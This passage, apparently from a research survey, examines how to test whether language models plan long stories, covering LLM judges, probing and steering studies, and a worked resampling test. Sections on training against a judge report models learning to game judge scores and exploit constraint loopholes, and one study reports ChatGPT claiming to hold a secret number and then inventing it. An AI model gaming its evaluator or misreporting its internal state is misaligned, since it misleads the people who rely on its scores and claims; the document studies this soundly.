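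*What is Good?* (2026) found a different pattern, mainly in a DeepSeek model. Simplifying the vocabulary of literary passages only slightly lowered the scores the model gave them, while changes to structure affected the scores far more. The model may have recognised some of the passages and scored them by reputation. This finding is also compatible with the earlier one, since removing fancy words from a good passage is a different test from adding them to a plain one.

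Heilig noticed that GPT later began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had changed the model to recognise them. If so, the published phrases no longer work as a test, but similar unpublished phrases might still fool the model. Newly written nonsense is therefore a better way to check a judge for this weakness.

### The Story Cloze Test

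The Story Cloze Test, an earlier test of story understanding, turned out to have a shortcut that even simple systems could use. Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced the test in 2016, in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. A system read the first four sentences of a story and chose between two endings. In one example, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that the two become good friends, rather than that Karen hates her roommate. People got practically every question right, while the best of the original systems got 58.5 per cent, not far above guessing.

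In *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017), Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel trained a system to choose between the endings without seeing the story. It got 72.5 per cent right, and their full system, which also read the first four sentences, got only 74.7 per cent. They estimated that people could get 78 per cent from the endings alone. Crowd workers had written both endings for each story. The wrong ones tended to differ in tone and wording, for example by being more negative, so somebody who hasn't read about the concert could still guess that Karen's hatred is the wrong ending.

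Rishi Sharma and colleagues revised the test in 2018, in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. They measured how the right and wrong endings differed, then collected a new set with a procedure designed to reduce those differences. The system that had led on the original test did much worse on the new one. The revision removed only some of the biases, so the researchers also recommended testing systems on sets that keep changing.

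The same trick can reveal a judge that ignores the earlier chapters. A researcher shows the judge only chapter 10 and asks how well the story prepared for the ending. If the judge gives about the same mark after reading all ten chapters, the mark depends on how chapter 10 is written. In a harder check, the researcher combines the first nine chapters of one version of the ferryman's story with the last chapter of another that has the same characters and a similar style. A judge that considers preparation should give the mismatched story a lower mark.

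### Repeated plots, memorised plots and short stories

A model can also score well by writing the same plot every time. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Weijia Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write many alternative storylines from the same prompt, then measured how often each plot element recurred. Across 100 short stories, the models' plot elements often recurred in other versions, and even in stories by the other model, while elements of the original human plots rarely did. *StoryScope* (Russell and colleagues, 2026) found that narrative choices, even without style, are usually enough to distinguish models' stories from people's.

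Reusing plots across stories inflates a model's scores for coherence and for setup and payoff, because a familiar plot already includes the setup its ending needs. It also inflates any quality score from a judge that reads one story at a time. Evaluators can guard against this by generating several dozen stories from the same prompt, counting how often the same plot recurs, and then requiring an ending that almost never appears in the batch.

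Memorised plots are a bigger problem, because the model may copy a whole chain of clues that a human author worked out. This also raises consistency scores, and a judge that recognises the source may give extra marks for the source's reputation. New prompts make this less likely, which is one reason Fein and colleagues used only stories posted since the start of 2023 in their test set. Changing the characters' names does little to prevent it, since the plot stays the same. Changing the ending works better, as in Wang and Kreminski's formal version of Aladdin, where Jafar marries Jasmine.

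Very short stories, like vague ones, get good consistency scores because they contain few facts to contradict. ConStory-Bench divides errors by length, but this corrects for only part of the problem. A test should also set a range of lengths, report unfinished stories as failures, and require a certain number of concrete facts early in the story that matter again near the end. Paired comparisons can have the opposite problem, as with the reward model that preferred longer stories, so both stories in a pair should be about the same length.

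### Training against the judge

If a company uses a judge's score as the reward in training, the model will learn whatever raises that score. Choosing among finished drafts has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 should be nearly five standard deviations apart. People preferred the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 per cent of the time. The reward model's choices were therefore useful, but a very large difference in its scores corresponded to only a modest gain for readers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on these new ones.

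Scores can also jump after training that has nothing to do with stories. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to flatter users less, using 400 prompts about politics and language technology. A judge trained on LitBench then chose the new Llama model's writing over the original's 88.2 per cent of the time, while the new model's EQ-Bench score was only slightly higher, at 42.0 compared with 40.2. The stories may have improved, though the two judges differ on how much. But the training did not teach plotting, so the higher win rate is poor evidence of better planning.

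A small bias in a reward can spread widely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models came to overuse the words "goblin" and "gremlin". A reward signal favoured mentions of these creatures, and such mentions then appeared in training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Retiring a "Nerdy" personality reduced mentions of goblins in one model, but they increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. Heilig found that a preference for pseudo-literary prose could also pass from one version of a model to the next when models judge each other's work.

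A habit of plotting could spread in the same way. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher marks to stories in which an object from chapter 1 returns in the last chapter. A model trained on those marks might bring back a watch, a key or a photograph in every story, and its score for payoffs would rise. It might learn to plan, because planting an object for later use is one way to earn the marks. But it could also learn to look back for an unused object when it reaches the end, which would earn the same score.

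Training a model against a judge inflates the scores that judge gives it, and probably the scores from similar judges. Blind evaluation by human readers is the best defence, followed by a judge from another company that wasn't used in the training. Reversing the order of the stories or asking the judge to explain its choice won't help, because the model has learned to write what the judge prefers in either position. When a developer reports a high score for stories, the first question is whether the same judge, or one trained on its verdicts, supplied the reward during training.

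### Is the test hard to game?

An overall quality score is easy to game, and a model can raise it without planning any further ahead. This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat, because ordinary training tends to produce whatever a judge scores highly. Such a score can still help someone choose a chatbot for writing fiction, as long as people agree with the judge's ratings, but it should carry very little weight as evidence of planning.

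Specific constraints are much harder to game if the researcher draws them at random after the model has been trained. The model can't have memorised a plot for an ending invented after its training, and a stock plot will rarely lead to that ending. The judge's task is also easier, because it has to determine whether a particular event happened and quote the passages that made it possible, rather than decide whether the story is good. A person can check the judge's answer against the text. The model judge in Wan and Chen's experiments caught nearly all the blunt contradictions they planted, and no judge does nearly as well on questions of taste.

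The constraint has to leave the preparation to the model. A prompt that says only that the daughter must shoot the lodger leaves the model to work out what the earlier chapters need, but one that also dictates the revolver and the key supplies the plan. The score should depend on the early chapters, because a model can still improvise until the last one. The model may also find a loophole in the wording, as the models did in the formal Western plots, so a person needs to read at least some of the stories that pass.

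Constraints also become less useful as tests the more they are used. A company could train a model on thousands of prompts with fixed endings until it learned a routine for them, such as having a character mention the murder weapon in every opening scene. New kinds of constraint would expose the routine but would make results harder to compare from year to year. Even a model that passes without such a routine has only prepared for an ending that somebody else chose, and it might still improvise when it has to come up with its own.

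## Looking for the plan inside the model

A model might pass even a well-designed story-writing test by following an outline in its reasoning text or by improvising skilfully. To find an implicit plan, researchers have to examine the model's activations. Some try to predict later text from the activations, and others change the activations to see whether the later text changes. Almost all of this work concerns single sentences and rhyming couplets, though one study from October 2026 looks at whole stories.

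### Reading later text from the activations

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the animal in a model's story is settled before the writing starts. The researcher records the activations after the model reads the prompt but before it writes, then notes which animal appears in the story. After training the probe on hundreds of these examples, the researcher tests whether it can predict the animal for new prompts.

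Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with very short continuations in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. After an opening about a big car named Dependable, for example, a model introduced a chatty parrot as the car cruised down the highway, and "parrot" was the tenth word of the sentence. The probes chose among four animals and were right clearly more often than the quarter of the time expected from guessing. They also beat guessing on a collection of stories they had not been trained on.

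Guessing is a weak baseline, though, because anyone who reads an opening sentence set beside a pond can predict a duck without looking at activations. The probes' accuracy also fell in the middle of the sentence before rising again near the animal. A model that was planning to mention a parrot would presumably still represent it mid-sentence, but the probes were trained only on activations from the prompt and may have missed the same information in another form. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences what the model writes.

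Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph before the model wrote it. They took the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break between two paragraphs. In one method, they copied these activations into a second copy of the model that had no other text to go on, and let it write. In the other, they trained a simple map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which another program turned back into words. They then measured how similar the results were to the paragraph that the model really wrote:

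| Source of the text | Average similarity (1 = same) |
|---|---|
| Model with no information | 0.20 |
| Model with copied activations | 0.43 |
| Model shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained map | 0.55 |
| Original model, rewriting the paragraph from the full text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. The trained map usually got the general subject right, with 76 per cent of its paragraphs in a related field or closer, but only 3 per cent matched the original in moderate detail. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the entire text from the activations just after the prompt. About half of these outlines had roughly the right subject, and only 24 per cent shared even minimal details with the real one.

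In a further experiment on when the information appears, Gemma 2 9B wrote a paragraph on one topic, such as blockchain, and then one on an unrelated topic, such as ancient Mayan architecture. Text decoded from just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. At the break, the similarity was 0.48. The prompt had set both topics, so the model could have prepared for the second while writing the first paragraph, but apparently it didn't, or at least not in a form this method could decode. A model with an outline of the ferryman's story might likewise look up what chapter 4 needs only when chapter 4 begins.

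### Information that the model may not use

Hanna and Ameisen's sequence of even numbers showed that text can be predictable without a plan. They also tested the objection on the animal stories. Their probes did about as well as the original ones on Llama 3 8B, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and, in every layer, replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the last token of the other. If those activations determined the animal, a prompt that normally led to a fox should now lead to the other prompt's animal.

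That happened less than 10 per cent of the time in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The probe had found information that predicted the animal, but the model seemed to make little use of it. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. If it had represented the fox at several tokens, replacing one of them might not change the animal.

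Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". A mouse or a squirrel could also be small and curious, so nothing before "fox" sets up a fox in particular. Even if the model chose the fox in advance, it did no backward planning. The revolver in the desk is different because the shooting depends on it.

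### Changing a rhyme before the model writes it

Couplets are convenient for this research because the first line determines what the second must rhyme with, and the rhyme comes at a predictable place. In the best-known experiment, from March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

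When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new rhyme is evidence of forward planning, and the loss of "like a starving" is evidence of backward planning, because it suggests the model had chosen those words to lead up to "rabbit". The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan its rhymes.

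A model can apparently represent more than one possible goal at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found evidence of this in route-finding puzzles with more than one correct route. In short puzzles, a model's activations before it answered held 7.6 times as much information about a correct route it did not take as about an unrelated decoy. In long puzzles the ratio was only 1.45. A researcher who searches a model's activations during chapter 1 of a story for signs of a single ending might therefore miss that the model is preparing for several.

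Maar and colleagues wanted a method that would work on many models without the expensive step of extracting features. They steered 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer from a rhyme with "wing" to a rhyme with "light", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and calculated

$$s = 1.5 \times \left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

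where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation in a given layer for lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ to the model's activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, and had the model finish what remained, here "Soaring above bathed in a golden". The model no longer had any reason to rhyme, so if it still tended to write "light" or a word that rhymes with it, the earlier words must have been leading to that rhyme. As a baseline, they measured how often such lines ended by chance in one of the other rhymes. All the models exceeded this baseline, and steered lines did about as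 well as ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that implicit planning exists even in models with 1 billion parameters.

The test is convincing evidence that the line leads to the rhyme, but weaker evidence of why. Words like "night", "light" and "bright" rhyme, but they also have related meanings. An average over lines that end in such words may push the model toward images of light, and the model could write "golden" because of that imagery rather than because it plans to end on "light". This would be an example of what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

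Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines and reached a more negative conclusion. When they traced how the larger models found rhymes, they saw little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the sound to rhyme with.

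The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a respectable rate given that it normally rhymed only 60 per cent of the time. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and steered the model toward the new rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the different words in the steered line did not make the new rhyme easier to produce.

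Planning over a shorter distance was more successful. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the feature for "night" or "dream" during a children's story, the largest model sometimes put the word in a suitable phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But only about 10 per cent of its outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it in this way.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model keeps the information about its rhyme. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as lines ending in "silent doom" and "silent dread". While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the second, a technique called activation patching. In one successful case, the model followed "doom" with a line ending in "a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

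In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although patching the last word of the line worked well in those two. Yet probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in all three of these large models. This strongly supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection, since two of the three models held information there that they did not seem to use. The 63 per cent figure is less certain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

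Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Maar and colleagues had found that two heads accounted for most of the effect of steering in the examples they analysed from Gemma 2 9B. In these models, at least, information about the rhyme seems to pass mainly through a few heads.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to represent a later word, and suppressing it had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. No feature met all these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word, so the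 researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that the model could solve. They were able to classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the program had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. The model put a comma after the name of the list because it was going to specify that item eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the later token, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

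One of their other examples looks like a false positive. The model had to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced what they took to be a plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find", the 18th token of the prompt. But the model can't have read "tetrahedral" by then, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing a feature can evidently disrupt later text even if the feature never represented a goal for that text.

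### Why the results conflict

The studies of couplets seem to contradict one another about backward planning, but they tested different things:

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Test of backward planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Do the words before the rhyme change to suit the new one? | Yes, in many examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word or line break | Does the second line lead to the rhyme by itself? | Yes, more often than chance |
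| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion | End of first line | Does the new line make the new rhyme easier to reach? | Little or no difference |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Last word and line break, separately | None | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Each point before the rhyme | Does suppressing the rhyme word change earlier words? | No |

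Differences in test design may explain much of the biggest disagreement, which is between Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen. Maar et al. removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could lead the model to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the line. Strong steering of that kind might produce the rhyme after almost any words, which would hide modest preparation. Maar et al. also tested only whether the preparation was greater than chance, which is a low bar.

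Steering is better evidence of planning when it works at the line break than when it works at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at the last word may simply make the model continue as if the line had ended differently, and the second line would then change whether the model planned it or improvised it. For steering to work at the line break, the model must have carried the rhyme there itself. Most open models respond to steering at the last word but not at the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui also found an effect there in one of these two models.

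The studies also looked for different kinds of plan. Nainani and colleagues looked for a specific word, while Maar and colleagues looked for any word with the right sound. A model might plan early for its line to end in "-ight" but select "light" or "night" only at the last moment. It would correctly fail the first test and pass the second.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between the models. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B the same carrot line and used similar methods on both, but found a plan only in Haiku. Running Hanna and Ameisen's test on Gemma-3-27B would help show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

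### Larger models and ordinary text

Larger models generally show more signs of planning. Dong and colleagues' probes worked better on larger models within each family, and Maar and colleagues found that larger models tended to score higher on their measures of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, smaller Qwen-3 models could calculate how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog", because they did not use the number in time to choose the verb. Models with 14 billion parameters or more got such sentences right.

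Size alone doesn't make a model use the information it represents. The rhyme became easier to decode at the line break as models grew in all three model families Ma and Rui tested, but Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, did not rely on it there. Their results give little basis for predicting what a much larger model would do.

Ma and Rui also tested whether models routinely represent words far in advance. They trained probes on 1,000 passages of general text to predict the token the model would write up to eight places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. The probes did far better in the couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens past the line break on average.

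This suggests that models represent a specific later word only when the task demands one. They may still represent other things about later text. For example, a model may not represent which word comes eight places later but still represent that the daughter and the lodger will quarrel. A study of stories has to look for events like this, which no single token represents.

### From a line of verse to a whole story

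The revolver and the shooting in the ferryman's story are 27,000 words apart, or about 36,000 tokens, which is about 4,500 times the distance from a line break to its rhyme. The first line of a couplet also sets the sound the model has to aim for, whereas in a story with an open ending the model chooses its own goal. A prompt can supply the ending, but then the methods for finding a plan become harder to apply. Nainani and colleagues, for example, do not classify a word as planned if it already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there.

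Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, have come closest to closing this gap. They told four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story", with reasoning turned off, and collected 500 stories from each, averaging about 1,300 words. A language model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and classified each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters, or in the outside world. An event could belong to more than one class. In the ferryman's story, the lodger's threat would count as a change between characters, and the shooting as a change both between characters and in the outside world. Human readers accepted 92 per cent of the events they checked.

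Probes at the end of each event predicted the classes of later events. In every model, they beat a baseline based on class frequency when predicting up to four events ahead, and in one model they did so up to nine ahead. Four events is about a third of an average story and much longer than a line of verse.

Jung and colleagues added the control that the animal study lacked. They trained similar predictors on the text of the story so far, without the model's activations. For the next event, these text-only predictors achieved between 57 and 81 per cent of the probes' improvement over the baseline. For later events, the probes did not significantly outperform both main text-only predictors in any model. The models may have represented later events, but the probes recovered little about them that could not also be predicted from the text.

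The next event began, on average, about 60 words later. That is the greatest distance in these stories at which the activations had a clear predictive advantage, and even there the probes predicted only a broad class of event. They could predict, for example, that something would soon change between the daughter and the lodger, but not that she would shoot him.

Jung and colleagues then tried steering OLMo-3.1-32B by pushing its activations along or against the direction that predicted changes between characters, throughout each story. With a strong enough push, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the quality of the stories dropped somewhat. The same method didn't give comparable control over Gemma, although the probes had worked at least as well on it. Even the OLMo result doesn't show planning, because the push continued at every token. It could have made each passage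 more likely to involve a conversation or a quarrel, without changing any goal the model had formed earlier.

Intervening only once would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose that at the end of chapter 1, a researcher removed the model's representation of the shooting. The text would still put the revolver in the desk, and the model could form the same plan again as soon as it reread that passage while writing chapter 2. An unchanged ending might then mean that the model had no plan, or that it had quickly recovered one. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to intervene before the model wrote about the desk and see whether the revolver disappeared too. None of the studies described here has done this for a story.

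### Training on a model's own writing

The models in these experiments may also plan less than differently trained models could. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on other people's text puts little pressure on a model to plan, building on Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument. Suppose the training text contains "an accountant" and the model predicts "a". The model receives only a small penalty for that one token, because the text then supplies the correct "an" and the model can still predict "accountant".

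If a model trains on its own output instead, nobody corrects the "a", so the model has to write "a accountant" or find another word, and the result may earn a lower reward. The difference could be much greater in a story. When a model learns from published mysteries, the author has already put the revolver in the desk, but when it learns from scores for its own stories, it has to put the revolver there itself. If it reaches chapter 10 without a weapon and the ending suffers, the low score also applies to its choices in chapter 1.

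The argument is plausible, but training of this kind might not produce implicit plans. One score for a 40,000-token story gives very little information about which early choice was at fault. A model could also get the same score by improvising better endings. And a reasoning model can write down its plan before it starts the story, which reduces the need to hold one in its activations.

The available comparisons support the argument only indirectly. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained further to follow instructions than in their base versions. On Nainani and colleagues' programming problems, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 on which the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The base model did plan in some of these, but it sometimes planned for the wrong token, so the extra training seems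 to have refined an existing ability. Hanna and Ameisen's own results are mixed. The base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an" and clearly worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

Instruction tuning often uses example answers that the model did not write, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of learning from the model's own output. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on its own stories and their scores, and another copy on the same number of stories by other writers. If the argument is right, changing an early representation of the ending should alter the opening chapters more in the first copy than in the second.

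## A worked test from prompt to verdict

Studies of activations have not yet found a plan for a whole story, but a researcher can also test for one without examining activations, by controlling what the model is told about the ending and having it write the same story many times. The test below uses the ferryman's story, in ten chapters of 3,000 words. Its results are invented to show the arithmetic, but figures credited to a named study are real.

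### Resampling the endings

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Write a ten-chapter story about a ferryman's widow who takes in a lodger", and its story ends with the daughter shooting the lodger. The researcher cuts the story at 25 per cent of its length, in the middle of chapter 3, and has the same model write the rest 50 times with the same settings. The researcher does the same from 75 per cent, in the middle of chapter 8, and sorts the 100 endings:

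| Ending | From 25% | From 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter shoots the lodger | 30 | 47 |
| The lodger moves out | 10 | 3 |
| The ferryman comes home alive | 6 | 0 |
| The widow marries the lodger | 4 | 0 |

Entropy measures how spread out the endings are, just as it does for next tokens:

$$H_{25} = -(0.60\log_2 0.60 + 0.20\log_2 0.20 + 0.12\log_2 0.12 + 0.08\log_2 0.08) \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

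$$H_{75} = -(0.94\log_2 0.94 + 0.06\log_2 0.06) \approx 0.33 \text{ bits}$$

Four equally common endings would give 2 bits, and a single ending would give 0.

Several published studies use parts of this method. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini read people's accounts of the Cinderella story or an average person's day. At each point it wrote 50 possible next utterances. A program sorted these by event and calculated their entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next step rather than the ending. Wagner and colleagues resampled the endings of their detective stories.

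Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough version in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer. Then, at every token in it, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent and had the model write 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to record how the continuations ended, and a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the mix of outcomes. In one question about an actress, the correct name was the most common answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote a wrong name. From then on, nearly every continuation gave the wrong answer.

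In one of the seven tasks Bigelow and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 received a first sentence and two possible last sentences, and had to write a five-sentence story that ended with one of them. Only 7 per cent of the stories had a sudden change in the odds, compared with 63 per cent of answers in a puzzle about the last letters of names. In many stories the odds drifted gradually from one ending toward the other. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated that the average chance of getting through a story without sampling a token that sharply changed the odds was 27 per cent. They suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, while a language model may decide as it goes. Somebody who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they mean "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a model might. However, GPT-3.5 is very old, and five sentences leave little room to plan.

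### What falling entropy shows

The fall from 1.57 to 0.33 bits shows that the ending became more settled between chapters 3 and 8, but not that the model wrote the earlier text to lead to that ending. An improvising writer's options also narrow as the story goes on. By chapter 8 the lodger has threatened the widow and the daughter knows where the key is, so a shooting is the obvious continuation even if the model didn't write those scenes to set one up.

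The spread at 25 per cent is more informative. The revolver is in the desk in all 50 continuations, but 20 of them have no shooting. Charles Dickens died before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and other writers later supplied their own endings. Wagner and colleagues use this case to distinguish the ending a writer may have had in mind from the range of endings that could follow the text. That distinction disappears for a plain language model, because its internal state depends only on its weights and the text. The model could have written any of the 20 endings without a shooting from the same state. At that point it may have leaned toward a shooting or kept several endings open, but it had not settled on one.

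If a reasoning model's notes contain "the daughter shoots the lodger", resampling from the story alone removes that plan, so it is better to resample both with and without the notes. If 49 of 50 continuations end in the shooting with the notes and only 30 do without them, the explicit plan was making that ending more likely.

Some models keep returning to the same ending, so if the entropy is low early in the story, the researcher should also have the model write 50 stories from the prompt alone. If 30 of those also end with the daughter shooting the lodger, the first two and a half chapters have not made that ending any more likely. Entropy also doesn't show which ending is most common. If 47 of 50 continuations end with the ferryman's return at 25 per cent and 47 of 50 end with the shooting at 75 per cent, the entropy is 0.33 bits both times, although the ending has changed completely.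 Wagner and colleagues similarly point out that a reader's false belief has low entropy too. The researcher should therefore report the counts alongside the entropy.

Endings can also be hard to sort. The scholars who checked guessed endings for Sui and colleagues often disagreed about whether one matched the real ending. Suppose all 50 continuations end the same way, but the sorter wrongly spreads one in ten evenly over the other three categories. The entropy would be about 0.63 bits instead of 0. Defining concrete categories before anyone reads the continuations should reduce such mistakes.

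### Giving the model a secret ending

To find out whether an ending shapes the text before it, the researcher has to change the ending and see whether the earlier text changes. In the two-ending test, the model writes 60 new stories from the same premise. For 30 of them, chosen at random, a private instruction says that the daughter shoots the lodger at the end. For the other 30, it says that she drowns him. A reader who hasn't seen the instruction reads the first five chapters of each story and guesses which ending is coming. The two endings need different preparation, but both are violent, so the reader can't tell them apart by a gloomy mood alone.

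Choosing an ending is part of planning, but a chatbot that writes one chapter per turn may have nowhere to store an ending it chose secretly. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove this limitation for games with a hidden answer. Suppose "cake" and "game" both fit the letters on the board, and the player guesses C. The host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". A model given only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so it can't give the right answer for both words. A reasoning model may well pick a word in its private reasoning, but the standard chat interface discards that reasoning before the next turn.

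The researchers also tested this by splitting games into parallel branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a different word that also fitted. Standard chat models of all sizes failed to stick to a single answer, while models that kept private notes did much better. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports a similar failure in five number-guessing games. ChatGPT claimed in every game to have a number in mind. When asked for the number at the end, it made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. A chatbot's claim to have a story's ending in mind may be no more reliable.

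The researcher therefore supplies the ending and repeats the instruction before every chapter. Because the model doesn't have to think of an ending or remember it, a good result shows only that it can plan toward a goal it is given. The test doesn't show whether the model plans without being asked.

Suppose the reader is right about 39 of the 60 stories. If the first halves contained no clues, each guess would be a coin toss, and the chance of doing at least this well would be

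$$P(X \ge 39) = \sum_{k=39}^{60} \binom{60}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.014$$

or about one in 70. So the first halves probably do differ according to the ending.

They may differ because some stories announce what is coming. A narrator might open with "This was the summer my sister shot a man." Baldelli and colleagues had the same problem with models that revealed the secret word. They counted those games as failures and scored consistency only on the rest. They could find the word with a text search, but here somebody has to read the chapters and mark any passage that gives the ending away. Suppose eight of the 60 stories do so, and the reader got all eight right. Excluding them removes most of the evidence, because it leaves 31 right out of 52, and a reader guessing at random would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time.

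Nobody seems to have published this test for long stories. The story task in *Forking Paths* also used two endings, but the model saw both and could pick whichever suited the text. Wagner and colleagues came closer in how they used readers. They had twenty people read detective stories one paragraph at a time, without knowing which model had written them, and guess among four suspects after each paragraph. But they didn't vary the culprit while keeping the premise fixed, so the guesses show how much the text revealed, not whether a different culprit would have changed the early chapters.

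### Ruling out other explanations

The word "shoots" in the instruction could make the model more likely to mention a revolver, even without any planning. To test for this, the researcher can add a shooting that has nothing to do with the ending. For example, the researcher might write that the ferryman's brother shot a man years ago and that the daughter drowns the lodger. In the matching version, the brother drowned a man and the daughter shoots the lodger. If readers guess the ending that matches the brother's crime, they are picking up words from the instruction. If they still guess the real ending, the model has used the instruction as a goal.

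In another control, the model writes the first five chapters before it receives an ending. Those chapters can't contain preparation for an ending that the researcher assigned later, so readers should be right about half the time. A better score would mean something else is giving the answer away, such as a file name or a reader who has seen chapter 6. The researcher also needs stories that are known to prepare for their endings, perhaps because a person wrote the necessary clues into the first half. If readers can't guess those endings either, the researcher can learn little about the model from a score near 50 per cent.

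The researcher can then remove the instruction and have the model continue each first half many times. Maar and colleagues used a shorter version of this test on couplets, regenerating only the last word. If the halves written for a shooting lead to shootings much more often than the halves written for a drowning, the preparation is in the text and doesn't depend on one reader's impressions.

None of these controls shows where the plan was. A model with reasoning on may have written an outline, so the researcher should run the test with reasoning on and off. Even with it off, the model could look up the ending in the prompt at any point. To claim an implicit plan, the researcher would also need activations that predict the later events better than the text so far does. Jung and colleagues found such an advantage only for the next event.

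### How far each result should move a belief

Suppose the researcher starts out thinking that the model is as likely to plan as not. If a share $a$ of planning models pass a test and a share $b$ of non-planning models pass it, the probability that a model which passes is a planner is

$$P(\text{planner} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5a}{0.5a + 0.5b} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

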